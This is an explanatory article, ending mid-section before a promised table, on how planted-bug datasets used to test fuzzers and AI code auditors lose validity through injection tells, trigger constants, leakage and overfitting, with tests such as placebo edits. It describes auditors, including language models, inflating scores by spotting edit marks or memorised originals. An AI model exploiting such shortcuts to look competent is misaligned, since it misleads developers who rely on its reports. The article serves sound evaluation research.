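# How Planted-Bug Datasets Lose Validity: Artifacts, Leakage and Overfitting

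## What a planted-bug dataset is and what its scores mean

A planted-bug dataset is a collection of working programs into which someone has inserted defects. Because the makers know where each defect is, they can count how many a reviewer finds. The reviewer, or auditor, may be a person, an analysis tool, a language model or a team of these. Software researchers use such datasets to compare bug-finding tools. AI developers use them to train critics, which are language models that describe the faults they find in a piece of work, and to test automated auditors of AI research code, where an unnoticed mistake can produce a false result.

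The score measures auditing skill only if the auditor found the bugs by understanding the code. An auditor could also score well by noticing that a line does not match the style of the lines around it, or by remembering the original program and spotting the difference.

### Why anyone plants bugs

Researchers plant bugs because nobody has a full list of the many bugs already in real code. If an auditor reports twelve bugs in a repository (a project's files together with their history), someone can check those twelve reports but can't tell how many other bugs the auditor missed. As Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues pointed out in *LAVA* (2016), nobody can measure how often a tool misses bugs without a set of known ones.

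The nearest substitute is to wait and see which bugs the maintainers fix. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 open-source repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that were present on that date and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had AI coding agents look for bugs in the old snapshots. The best run found 20.8% of the listed bugs, and at most 8.1% of the reports in any run matched the list. Most of the unmatched reports still described real bugs. A panel of language-model judges, instructed to demonstrate each bug on a real input, confirmed 84% of them. A person who graded a sample blind agreed with the panel on 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict.

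The list was therefore far from complete. Paina and colleagues estimate that even if a perfect finder had reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years, only 26–47% of its reports would have matched the list. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, has the same problem on a smaller scale because each code change comes with one known defect and may contain others. It therefore calls its main score a "known-defect detection rate".

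Planting bugs provides a known total, so if a team plants 100 and the auditor finds 40, the auditor missed 60. That total covers only the planted bugs, though, and the choice of bugs can inflate an auditor's score. In *PROBE*, wrong arithmetic, wrong comparisons and similar local errors made up 19% of what the agents reported but 10% of what maintainers fixed. Incomplete handling of inputs made up 8% of what the agents reported and 18% of what maintainers fixed. Those agents would probably score higher on a planted set full of arithmetic errors than they did on the maintainers' list. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of hardware designs, reports that its synthetic bugs similarly hid misses, and it recommends using real defects where possible.

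### What an item contains

Each item starts from host code, the original program. An injector, which can be a person, program or model, edits the code to insert a bug, and the answer key records where the bug is and what it does. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of language models checking other models' work, each record holds the error's location, type and severity, the original and injected text, a description and the correct answer. The study planted five errors in each of 30 artifacts and warns that the key lists these errors but may omit others.

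The item also needs proof that the edit has an effect. For ordinary software, this can be a test that used to pass and now fails. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to its training data. Machine-learning code often has no such test, since a broken training run may finish normally and print a plausible number. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the whole pipeline. A set of edits passes if the run crashes, or if its score gets worse by more than three standard deviations of the clean version's run-to-run variation, or by more than 10% if that variation is unknown. *BuggyMLE* also applies each edit alone to the clean code to see which ones matter.

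The last part is the clean twin, the same code without the planted bug. It exposes auditors that report bugs in correct code. The reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct designs, so they would have looked excellent on a dataset with no correct designs.

Injectors come in four kinds:

- Fixed mutation rules make small mechanical changes, such as swapping true for false or altering a number.
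- Program analysis follows a program's input through a run and inserts a flaw that a particular input will trigger, as in *LAVA*.
- Paid people write plausible mistakes into code by hand, as OpenAI's contractors did to make training data for a critic.
- Language models and agents write a bug on request, in some cases after exploring and running the whole repository, as in *BuggyMLE*.

The kind of injector affects how much of its output is usable. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) compared the rule-based tool mutmut with language models on 164 short Python problems. The goal was to create bugs that pass a problem's basic tests but fail a much larger hidden set. Of mutmut's 2,841 edits, 4.4% did so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which saw the basic tests and made one edit per problem, succeeded on 87.8% of problems. Without seeing those tests, the same model succeeded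 on 12.2%, so most of the gain came from access to the tests.

### Bugs that do nothing and twins that are not clean

Some planted "bugs" change a program's text but not its behaviour, and no general procedure can tell these edits apart from real faults. Kiele and colleagues cite estimates that 5–20% of rule-generated edits have no effect on behaviour. In *BuggyMLE*, 97 of the 364 edits in the initial, unfiltered pool (26.6%) did not materially change the test score. If such edits stay in the dataset, an auditor loses marks for correctly ignoring them.

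But a missing effect is only weak evidence that an edit is harmless, because whether an effect appears depends on what one measures. Kiele and colleagues manually checked 65 edits that had passed even the hidden tests. Only 9 truly had no effect, 49 were real bugs that the tests had missed, and the other 7 depended on ambiguities in the problem statement. The edits discarded from *BuggyMLE* raise a similar doubt. Of the 97, 94 changed at most the validation score, the figure a developer watches during training. Someone auditing research code might well want to know about a corrupted validation score, since researchers use it to choose between models.

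Clean twins have the opposite problem because they can contain real bugs that nobody planted. Wu and colleagues excluded 16 of their 200 training repositories because automated audits flagged every repair attempt on them for suspected target leakage, meaning that the model's inputs contained the answer. The suspected source was the supposedly clean base code. The *PROBE* result also indicates that maintained repositories contain many real bugs that nobody has fixed. "Clean" can therefore only mean free of the planted bug, and an auditor that reports a genuine fault in a clean twin is scored as raising a false alarm.

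One way to handle this is to make the label relative. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) pairs written designs of machine-learning experiments with versions that contain one deliberate flaw, and asks a model which of the two is sounder. The original need not be perfect, because the altered design only has to be worse in the respect that was edited. Even so, the paper estimates from a human review that 86% of the pairs are valid (95% interval 81–91%). In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the method had changed but not that it had clearly become worse.

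### A worked example

In an invented example, a team takes 20 public machine-learning research repositories and plants five bugs in each, one per file. An item is one such file, which the auditor sees with the rest of the repository unaltered. Each of the 100 buggy files has a clean twin. The auditor reviews each of the 200 files in a separate session, so it never compares a file with its twin, and either passes the file or names a fault.

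Here is one of the bugs, with the removed line marked by a minus and the added line by a plus:

```diff
 X_train, X_test = split(X, test_size=0.2, seed=0)
-mean, std = X_train.mean(axis=0), X_train.std(axis=0)
+mean, std = X.mean(axis=0), X.std(axis=0)
 X_train = (X_train - mean) / std
 X_test = (X_test - mean) / std
```

The code rescales each column of the data by its average and spread. The clean version computes these from the training data alone, but the buggy version uses all the data, so every rescaled training value depends slightly on the test set, which is meant to represent unseen data. The buggy version runs without crashing, and its reported accuracy may rise slightly or not change at all, so a check that looks only for a worse score would discard the bug. A better check is to change one number in the test rows and see whether the rescaled training data change. They change only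 in the buggy version. This is a realistic mistake. Wu and colleagues' list of practices that their planted bugs violate includes fitting such scalers only on training data.

Recall is the share of planted bugs that the auditor finds. If it finds 40 of the 100 and names the right fault each time, its recall is 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that it flags as buggy. If it flags 10 of the 100 clean twins, the rate is 10%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Prevalence is the share of items that are buggy, which is 50% here only because the team made one clean twin per bug.

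Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, because an auditor that flags every file reaches 100% on both. Precision has a different weakness, which is that it depends on prevalence. Write p for prevalence, R for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. If the auditor names the right fault in every buggy file that it flags, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)f).

If the same auditor goes through 1,000 ordinary files, of which 50 contain a bug like these, and performs at the same rates, it finds 20 of the bugs and flags 95 sound files. Its precision falls from 80% to about 17%, even though its skill has not changed. Precision on a half-buggy dataset is therefore a poor guide to how many reports a user would have to throw away.

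### What a shortcut does to the score

Now suppose that some of the bugs can give themselves away. Let r be the auditor's true recall, the share of bugs it would find by understanding the code, and let a shortcut expose a share a of the bugs regardless of whether the auditor understands them. The shortcut adds to the score only where understanding would have failed, on the remaining 1 − r. Observed recall is then

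R = r + (1 − r)a.

With r = 0.40 and a = 0.30, this comes to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.58. In the example, the auditor finds 40 bugs by understanding them and 18 of the other 60 through the shortcut.

The formula assumes that the shortcut is independent of the bug's difficulty, which may not hold. Observed recall stays at 0.40 if all 30 exposed bugs are among the 40 that the auditor would have found anyway, and rises to 0.70 if all 30 are among those it would have missed. There is some reason to expect overlap between the exposed bugs and those the auditor would have found, because in *BuggyMLE*, Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of the bugs that a model judge had rated most realistic and 27–28% of the less realistic ones. If crude edits are both easier to find and more likely to be exposed by the shortcut, 0.58 overstates the inflation. The strength of this correlation will differ between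 datasets.

Under the independence assumption, a shortcut also narrows the gap between the measured recalls of auditors who use it. Two auditors with true recalls of 0.40 and 0.60 would score 0.58 and 0.72, which shrinks a 20-point gap to 14. If only one auditor uses the shortcut, the ranking can reverse. An auditor with a true recall of 0.40 who uses it would score 0.58 and rank above one with a true recall of 0.50 who doesn't.

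Clean twins do not expose this, because a shortcut that fires only on edited files adds no false alarms. With the shortcut, the auditor in the example still flags 10 clean twins, but its correct flags rise from 40 to 58 and its precision from 80% to 85%, so it looks better on every measure.

Shortcuts can arise in several ways. The injection may leave a mark in the code, called a tell, such as an odd comment or a change of style. Ebadian and colleagues screen their pairs for wording that reveals which version was altered. Traces around the code, such as a commit, a timestamp or a public copy of the original, can reveal the edit to an auditor that doesn't understand the code. A language model's training data may include the host code or the dataset itself, so Ebadian and colleagues put a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps detect such contamination, in their released files.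 Even if nothing has leaked, developers who score many versions of an auditor on the same 100 bugs and keep the best will tend to get one that suits those bugs in particular.

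## Marks that injection leaves in the code

Some of the marks an injector leaves are visible in a single file, such as a comment written in a different style from the others. Other marks are visible only across many items. A reversed comparison sign is an ordinary mistake, but if every bug in a dataset is a reversed comparison sign, an auditor can ignore all code except the comparisons.

### Kinds of tell

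Wording is often the easiest to notice. Here is the scaling bug from the worked example again, as a language model might write it into a file that otherwise has short names and no comments:

```python
# Use all available rows for more stable normalization statistics
feature_mean, feature_std = compute_normalization_stats(X)
X_train = (X_train - feature_mean) / feature_std
```

The planted code has longer names than the rest of the file, a helper function with only one caller, and a comment justifying the choice that makes the code wrong. An auditor that flags every such comment would catch the bug without knowing that test data must stay out of training.

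An injector can also reveal an edit by leaving a nearby comment unchanged. Suppose the original file has the comment "statistics from training rows only" and the injector changes only the line below it, so the comment now contradicts the code. Programmers also leave outdated comments, so noticing the contradiction is a real reviewing skill. Noticing it inflates the score only if planted bugs have outdated comments more often than real bugs do.

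The form of the edit matters when the injector repeats itself. A mutation rule might turn `if val_loss < best_loss` into `if val_loss > best_loss`, so that the program saves the worst model instead of the best one. An auditor that has learned the rule can check the comparisons and skip the rest. A fixed trigger is easier still to find:

```python
if step == 48611:
    lr = lr * 10
```

There is little reason for training code to compare the step count with an arbitrary number. A search for such numbers would find this line, regardless of what happens to `lr` (the learning rate).

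The location of planted bugs also narrows the search. If an injector checks its bugs by running the default experiment, it can keep only bugs that this run reaches. Real bugs also occur in code that the default run doesn't reach, such as code for resuming an interrupted run or for repeating the experiment with one component removed. An auditor tuned to the dataset could ignore that code without lowering its score.

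Finally, the edit may not match the style of the code around it. In a file that uses `x.mean(0)` everywhere else, one line might read `np.mean(x, axis=0)`, or only one function might declare its argument types. Projects with several authors are full of such differences, so a mismatch is weak evidence in a single file. Mismatches become useful to an auditor when most of the odd lines in a dataset are planted.

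### LAVA and its four-byte trigger

The best measurements of how much these marks help a tool find planted bugs come from research on fuzzers, which find bugs by running a program on huge numbers of inputs and watching for crashes. Variable names and comments don't affect most fuzzers, but the form and placement of the bugs do.

LAVA, the injector that Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues built, plants memory errors in C programs. It runs the program on a sample input and tracks where each input byte goes, looking for bytes that have decided few or no branches and that the program has done little arithmetic with. Changing these bytes doesn't send the program down a different path, so LAVA can use them as a trigger. It then alters an argument of a later function call so that the call causes a memory error if those bytes hold one particular 4-byte value.

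In the paper's running example, `b` holds the unused bytes and the call copies data to the address `d`:

```c
memcpy(d, s, n + c);                          // original
memcpy(d + (b == 0x6c617661) * b, s, n + c);  // planted bug
```

The comparison equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so for almost every input the added term is zero and the copy works as before. If `b` matches the constant, the destination moves by about 1.8 billion bytes and the program writes outside its own memory. The constant is the word "lava" in ASCII.

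Often the unused bytes are no longer available at the point of attack, so LAVA adds a call to `lava_set`, which stores them, and a call to `lava_get`, which fetches them later. Finally, it recompiles the program, runs it on an input with the right four bytes and keeps the bug only if the program crashes. In the first four programs Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tried, between 9.6% and 53.2% of the tested candidates passed.

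Anyone with the source code could find the bugs that use these functions by searching for `lava_get`. The paper checked realism by measuring how far through a run the program reads the bytes and how soon it uses them. Many bugs did well on these measurements because the program behaves normally until it copies the bytes. But the measurements cover only position in the run, not how recognisable the trigger is.

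The LAVA-M dataset consists of bugs that LAVA injected into four small Unix utilities, with 28 in `uniq`, 44 in `base64`, 57 in `md5sum` and 2,136 in `who`. An overall score on these 2,265 bugs would mostly be a score on `who`, and many of the bugs in `who` resemble each other. In a first trial, a fuzzer and a symbolic-execution tool, which treats a program's conditions as equations and solves them, had five hours per program and together found 41 bugs. Each of the 18 bugs that the symbolic tool found in `who` relied on one of two groups of unused bytes.

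The injection also created unintended faults, such as reads through uninitialised pointers. The tools found some of these, and the team had to remove them and repeat the runs.

Only two of the 41 bugs appeared in both tools' results. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues took this as a sign that LAVA's bugs did not favour one search strategy. That inference was reasonable on the evidence they had, but neither tool's results showed what a tool could do once someone adapted it to the trigger.

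### Copying out the constants

Four bytes can hold about 4.3 billion different values, and a fuzzer that guesses at random gets no feedback when it is close, because three correct bytes have the same effect as none. AFL, one of the most widely used fuzzers, can run hundreds of inputs per second (Karamcheti, Mann and Rosenberg, 2018, *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling*). At 500 per second, it would need about 99 days to try every value at a single position in the input.

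But the compiled program has to contain the constant in order to compare the input with it. A standard tool can list all the constants in a program, and AFL can use that list as a dictionary, pasting its entries into the inputs it generates. With 1,000 constants and a 1,000-byte input, there are about a million combinations of constant and position. At the same speed, AFL could try them all in 33 minutes, which would cover every bug in the program with this kind of trigger.

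Dictionaries are a legitimate aid to fuzzing. Karamcheti and colleagues describe a small web server that rejects any input without a command word such as "REQUEST", and a fuzzer given these words gets much further into it. But a dictionary helps far more on a dataset in which each bug triggers only on a particular constant.

Another technique splits the 4-byte comparison into four one-byte comparisons. Each correct byte then takes the program into new code, which the fuzzer detects, so at the right position it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had foreseen that how a program makes the comparison could favour certain tools, and recommended a mixture of triggers for a full evaluation. LAVA-M has only one kind of trigger because the team's other kinds interfered with each other when many bugs were put into the same program.

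Researchers evaluated five new fuzzers on LAVA-M in the two years up to 2018. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, a review of 32 fuzzing papers, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) warned that LAVA-M's bugs "follow a simple pattern". They cited later experiments by LAVA's creators in which relatively simple techniques could find all the bugs. They also knew of no independent study of whether LAVA-M, or a second popular suite of purpose-built buggy programs, resembled real software.

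In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) did such a study. Three of the five researchers had also worked on LAVA. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets for 733,000 CPU-hours. The targets were the four LAVA-M programs and 16 programs from Rode0day, a recurring bug-finding competition that mostly used newer versions of LAVA. In eight experiments, they varied the running time from one to 28 days and tested the effects of the dictionary, access to the source code and the number of processors.

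In the 24-hour runs, AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs without a dictionary of constants and 655 with one. The dictionary contains no description of any fault in the programs. A developer who had added dictionary support to AFL could have reported a very large improvement in bug-finding, but most of it would have come from the way LAVA builds its triggers.

### Why harder equations failed

Some of the Rode0day programs contain bugs with a more complicated trigger, which Bundt and colleagues had added to LAVA. It takes three unused values from the input, x, y and z, and a constant C that is different for each bug. The program crashes only if the values satisfy one of these equations:

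- C(x + y) = z
- xy − z = C
- (x + 2)(y + 3)(z + 1) = C

Copying C into the input once should no longer be enough. The intended solution to one such bug in `tcpdump`, a network traffic analyser, used three values made of printable characters, whose product and difference had to produce a specific number.

Several fuzzers found a much easier solution. The bug has the second form, and setting y = 1 and z = 0 reduces it to x = C, which is the old LAVA trigger. Setting x = y = 0 also works, leaving −z = C. A fuzzer can set all three values freely because LAVA chose them for their lack of influence on the rest of the program. Even AFL, which can't solve equations, found the bug in week-long runs, probably because C was in its dictionary.

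The other two forms have similar weaknesses. In the first, setting x = 1 and y = 0 gives z = C. As written, that equation also holds for any C when all three values are zero. The third is a little harder to satisfy by simple copying, since setting y = z = 0 leaves 3(x + 2) = C, but a symbolic-execution tool can solve that linear equation at once. Making the formula look harder did little to stop an auditor who could choose all of its inputs freely.

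### Where the bugs lie

To ensure that its bugs are reachable, LAVA can only plant them in code that runs on its sample input. Bundt and colleagues measured the effect on three programs that also had known natural bugs: `tcpdump`, the database SQLite and `file`, which identifies file types. They defined a "main path" as the steps between pieces of code that fuzzers typically discovered in less than an hour. Of the 204 planted bugs, 172 lay at most one step from that path, including all of those in `file`.

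The same versions of the software contained at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs. In the entire experiment, no fuzzer found any of them.

The set-up explains much of that result, which makes it weaker evidence against planted bugs than it appears. Most of the natural bugs become visible only with a memory checker, which stops a program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. The team ran the fuzzers without one because LAVA's bugs crash the program anyway. For `tcpdump`, all 17 of the natural bugs that the team examined also required different command-line options from the ones in the competition, so no input could have reached the faulty code.

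The team had inputs known to trigger 35 of the natural bugs, so it could check how close the fuzzers had come to them. In SQLite, the fuzzers never reached 3,507 of the 10,454 blocks of code that these inputs pass through. In `file`, they missed only 13 of 1,831. Two of the four natural bugs in `file` needed no memory checker, which makes them the fairest comparison with the planted ones. To reach either one, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions not on the main path.

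Two bugs are a small sample, and `file` is an unusual program. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing it continuously for years, so the remaining natural bugs were ones that fuzzers struggle to find, while the planted bugs had not been filtered this way. Bundt and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it is a common situation for security-relevant software. They report in a footnote that improved versions of two of the fuzzers later found three of the four bugs in `file`, though only occasionally and never more than one in a 24-hour trial. The evidence therefore supports the claim that LAVA's bugs are easier to find than the natural bugs left in heavily tested programs. It is weaker evidence about natural bugs in new code, which an auditor of new research software would mostly see.

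Moving the bugs further from the main path makes fuzzing results harder to interpret. One Rode0day program, a JPEG decoder, had 97 bugs just beyond the code that earlier inputs had reached. All the fuzzers together found one of them. These bugs come without triggering inputs, and some may be impossible to trigger, so nobody can say how many of the other 96 the fuzzers missed.

Bundt and colleagues still consider planted bugs useful for testing fuzzers, because injection supplies many known bugs with little effort and makes it practical to compare tools. They want to improve injection by modelling triggers on the conditions that set off natural bugs, making constants useless to copy, and spreading bugs more evenly through the program. They admit that spreading bugs evenly is difficult. An injector that uses equation-solving to reach deeper code would plant bugs where equation-solving works,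 and some of the fuzzers under test rely on the same technique.

Klees and colleagues leaned towards real programs with known bugs, since those are more certain to resemble what a tool encounters in practice, but they still accepted LAVA-M as a possible part of an evaluation. Karamcheti and colleagues had tested a modified version of AFL on both. It did clearly better on programs with human-written bugs, but its results on LAVA-M were less conclusive. They suggest that the small number of programs or the artificial bugs may be the reason.

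### Bugs written by language models

A language model doesn't follow a fixed procedure, so its bugs need not share one trigger or one kind of edit. But it also writes names and comments, which the fuzzers run on LAVA ignored and an auditor that reads code will see. Few studies have measured how much these or other signs of injection matter in model-written bugs, and none of those described here is nearly as large as the fuzzing experiment.

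*RTLReviewBench* gave 12 language models 42 hardware designs to review, each in two buggy versions. One version contained a mistake that a model had made while writing the design, and the other had a single operator changed mechanically. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 genuine mistakes and 9 of 504 changed operators. The paper suggests that a changed operator stands out as one visible symbol, whereas a model's own mistake sits in code that the model generated to look right. That is plausible, but a changed operator may also just be a simpler bug, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. It also didn't test bugs that a model had planted on purpose.

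Two studies tested whether readers can distinguish model-made bugs from historical ones. *SWE-Synth* (2025) recruited 11 people with Python experience and used 200 bugs from GitHub and 200 its own system had generated. The participants labelled 55.17% correctly. They labelled 64.77% of the real bugs as real, but also 54.89% of the synthetic ones. The published error counts imply 377 labels in total, which puts the result about two standard errors above chance. The participants also saw a short description of each bug written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they weren't judging the code alone.

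In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with two language models as judges. A coding agent had planted bugs in six Java projects, and the team matched 700 of them with 700 historical bugs of similar edit size from the same projects. The judges saw pairs of code changes and had to pick the more realistic one. They chose the historical bug in 51.64% and 52.14% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. To check that the judges could notice tells, the team added conspicuous marks to 100 of the planted bugs, and accuracy on those pairs rose to 92.00% and 84.50%.

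This is good evidence that a model can plant bugs without leaving obvious marks in the changed lines. It doesn't rule out subtler marks, since neither judge had practised on labelled examples, and a classifier trained on them might do better. The pairs were also matched by edit size, so the test couldn't show whether size helps give planted bugs away. The judges saw only the changes, so they couldn't compare the new lines with the style of the rest of the file.

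They also could not consider placement, where *WitnessGym* has a constraint much like LAVA's. Its agent plants bugs only in functions that an existing test runs, and Qi and colleagues keep a bug only if that test exposes it. They remove the test before the evaluation, but an auditor that knew the rule could still concentrate on well-tested code, where one would least expect an obvious bug to survive in a real project.

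Comments in machine-learning code deserve particular suspicion. The agent that planted the bugs in *BuggyMLE* wrote inline comments to justify its changes, like the invented example above about "more stable" statistics. Wu and colleagues report that a domain expert found 27 of 30 randomly chosen bugs plausible for production code, and that a model judge gave a realism score of 4 or 5 out of 5 to nearly half of the bugs it rated. Neither figure measures how much the comments help an auditor. A plausible bug can still be easy to spot if it sits under the only comment in the file that argues for a design decision.

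*Tricky²* (2026), which adds model-made errors to programs that already contain human ones, tells the model to insert exactly one new bug and to avoid comments and formatting changes. If the model obeys, this should remove several signs of injection in wording and style. Leaving every comment alone avoids comments that fit the edit too well, but sometimes a comment will still describe the old behaviour and no longer match the code.

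The problem is worse when a model writes the surrounding code as well as the bug. *RXSynth* (2026), a collection of generated Java methods with runtime errors, warns that a method can contain a genuine defect while the code around it differs substantially from real code. To reduce the difference, its pipeline gives the model complete, real examples of buggy and repaired code. Checking that the bug works does not rule out marks of generation, because they may be in lines unrelated to the bug.

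In deep learning, researchers have paid little attention even to the more basic question of whether artificial faults behave like real ones. They create these faults either by changing the code or data before training a network, or by altering the trained network. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed and Makedonski (2025) set out to compare both kinds with real faults, and reported that nobody had done so systematically before.

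## How to test whether an auditor reads the edit or finds the bug

The obvious way to look for tells is to train a classifier, a model that here would sort code into tampered and clean. In the running example, the team could show it each of the 100 buggy files next to its clean twin and have it pick the tampered one. The team would train it on 19 of the 20 repositories, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this until every repository has been left out once.

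Suppose the classifier chooses correctly in 60 of the 100 pairs. Pure guessing would land at least this far from 50 in about 5.7% of attempts (an exact two-sided p-value of 0.057), so the team has no significant evidence of tells at the usual 5% level, but no good evidence of their absence either. If the classifier recognises the edit in a share t of the pairs and guesses in the rest, it is right in t + (1 − t)/2 of all pairs, so 60% correct implies t = 0.20. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 50% to 70%, which is compatible with any t from 0 to 0.39. These calculations treat the choices as independent, although each repository supplies five of them.

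High accuracy doesn't prove that the edit left marks, because the classifier may have found the bug itself. In the scaling example, it could pick the tampered file because of the out-of-place comment or because it has learned that test rows must not influence the training data. Failure is easier to interpret because it means any marks are too subtle for that classifier, though a stronger auditor might still notice them.

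### OpenAI's tamper classifiers

OpenAI ran this test in 2024 on the bugs it had collected to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 generation of models (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors took Python code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also had access to a critic and had to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to find.

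The team then trained language models of several sizes to tell tampered code from clean code. Small models struggled, and accuracy improved smoothly with size. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

The small models' difficulty is good evidence that the contractors didn't leave crude marks. If they had always left a particular kind of comment, a small model could have learned to look for it. The improvement with size is ambiguous, because larger models are better at both noticing subtle marks and understanding code. The training data add to the ambiguity, because McAleese and colleagues mixed in a lot of other good and bad code to get the best classifiers they could. That code would teach a model about faults in general, as well as about the contractors' habits.

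The 54% catch rate shows that the critics did not depend entirely on the cues the largest classifier had learned. They may have used other traces of the edit, and we can't tell how much the classifier's cues helped them without their catch rate on the remaining nine-tenths of cases. Even if that rate were higher, the cues might not be the reason, because bugs that fool a large classifier may be harder to find. McAleese and colleagues concluded only that training a classifier is not enough to bring out everything a model knows about a piece of code.

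### The placebo-edit test

A better test changes the code without breaking it. If an auditor reacts to the edit rather than the bug, it should also react to a harmless edit by the same injector. For the planted scaling code with the long names and the helper function, a placebo could look like this:

```python
# Use the training rows for more stable normalization statistics
feature_mean, feature_std = compute_normalization_stats(X_train)
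X_train = (X_train - feature_mean) / feature_std
```

It has the same helper, the same long names and nearly the same comment as the buggy version, but it computes the statistics from the right rows. The test then goes as follows:

1. The injector writes a placebo edit for each file, under the same instructions about length, position and comments as for the bug.
2. The team checks that the placebo changes nothing, for example by running both versions with the same random seed and comparing the outputs.
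3. The auditor reviews the buggy, placebo and untouched versions in separate sessions and random order, without knowing that placebos exist.
4. The team counts how many files of each kind the auditor flags, for whatever reason.

Suppose that the auditor flags 58% of the buggy files, 30% of the placebo files and 10% of the untouched ones. The edit itself then accounts for 20 points of the placebo rate, the difference between 30% and 10%. To correct the recall, let B be the flag rate on buggy files and P the rate on placebo files. If the auditor understands a share r of the bugs and flags the other buggy files as often as it flags placebos, then B = r + (1 − r)P. This is the earlier shortcut formula with P as the shortcut, and solving it for r gives

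corrected recall = (B − P) / (1 − P) = (0.58 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.40.

If the baseline were the untouched files, as in an ordinary clean-twin comparison, the same calculation would give (0.58 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 53%, which is 13 percentage points too high.

The corrected figure is also less precise than the raw one, because it combines the sampling error of two rates. With 100 files of each kind, its standard error is about 8 points if the files are independent, so the 95% interval is roughly 24% to 56%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many files.

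The correction assumes that placebos carry the same marks as the bugs and are harmless. The first assumption can fail because a model may write a long justification for a wrong line but not for a correct one. The second is hard to verify. When Kiele and colleagues examined 65 edits that had passed every test, most were real bugs. If a placebo contains a hidden bug and the auditor finds it, P rises and the corrected recall is too low.

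The formula also assumes that the edit is equally likely to trigger a flag whether or not the auditor understands the bug. Without this assumption, the same three rates are consistent with a true recall as low as 28%, if the edit triggers flags only on bugs that the auditor doesn't understand, or as high as 58%, if it triggers them only on bugs that the auditor would have found anyway.

A more serious weakness is that an auditor can use a tell to decide where to look. Suppose it notices the odd comment, checks the line beneath it carefully, and flags the file only if that line is wrong. It will clear the placebos and pass the test, but it will do worse on ordinary bugs with no odd comment above them. One way to detect this is to add several placebo edits to each buggy file. An auditor that reads every line should do almost as well as before, whereas one that looks for oddities has more places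 to check and is more likely to miss the bug.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used a design close to this one to test AI reviewers of research papers in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They made two kinds of edit to nearly 150 papers. Some broke the paper's logic, for instance by turning a correlation into a causal claim or by weakening a result without changing the conclusion drawn from it. Others were harmless, such as changing American spelling to British, switching between active and passive voice, or moving the tables to the end. The study compared the reviews of each edited paper with the review of the original on score, share of positive statements and attention to soundness, and found that breaking the logic had no significant effect.

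The harmless edits are useful for measuring how much reviews change when a paper's substance stays the same, but they aren't true placebos. For the harmless edits, Dycke and Gurevych made simple surface changes to randomly chosen paragraphs, whereas the damaging edits rewrote claims and results tied to a paper's main finding. This difference matters little for their negative result, because the reviewers didn't react to the damaging edits. If they had, the harmless edits could not have shown whether the reviewers were responding to the faulty logic or to signs of a rewritten claim.

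### Hiding the bug and asking for an explanation

The team can also resolve the classifier's ambiguity by hiding the bug. If the classifier gets only information that can't reveal the bug, any success must come from marks left by the edit. For the scaling example, the team could provide the number of comments in each function, the length of the names and the spacing, but none of the words or operations. This excludes the words of the comment because "use all available rows" describes the bug as well as marking the edit.

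If the classifier still picks the tampered file in 75 of 100 pairs, it recognises about half of the edits without seeing the fault. A result near 50 clears only the features the classifier was given, because marks in the hidden part remain untested. The classifier's score also doesn't show that a particular auditor uses these marks. Showing that requires a test of the auditor itself, such as the placebo test.

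Asking the auditor to explain the fault checks each detection individually. In the CriticGPT study, contractors read the description of the inserted bug and rated whether the critique had pointed out that bug. They agreed with each other more on this question than on the others, such as whether a critique contained nitpicks. If a score counts only explained bugs, a flag based only on an odd comment gets no credit. The placebo correction does not apply to this score because unexplained flags are already excluded.

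An explanation doesn't show how the auditor came to look at the line, so the test with several placebo edits is still necessary. The auditor also needs a limit on how many problems it can report, because an auditor that lists 30 possible problems will sometimes describe the right one by luck. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the inserted bug. Asking for a demonstration is stricter than asking for an explanation. For the scaling bug, the test could require the auditor to name a change to the test rows that alters the rescaled training data.

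Many evaluations don't require an auditor to explain the error. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a test of error-finding in machine-learning papers, a model returns up to ten passages in order of importance. It gets credit if any of them matches a passage affected by the inserted error, even if it doesn't say what is wrong. GPT 5, the best of the five models tested, found 9.0% of the errors with its top passage and 39.1% with all ten.

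### Swapping the injector

If an auditor has adapted to one injector's habits, its score should fall when another injector plants the bugs. The new bugs may also be harder, so the comparison needs a second auditor that has had no chance to adapt. Suppose the adapted auditor drops from 58% to 44% and the other from 45% to 43%. The extra 12 points probably come from the first auditor's adaptation to the first injector's habits. Both injectors should work on the same files and plant the same kinds of bug.

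Xi and colleagues started with 623 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference and used two injectors, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5. Each model extracted a paper's main claims and wrote an error that would undermine each one. Filtering left 448 papers with a Gemini error and 265 with a GPT 5 error. The table gives the share of errors that each auditor found within ten passages.

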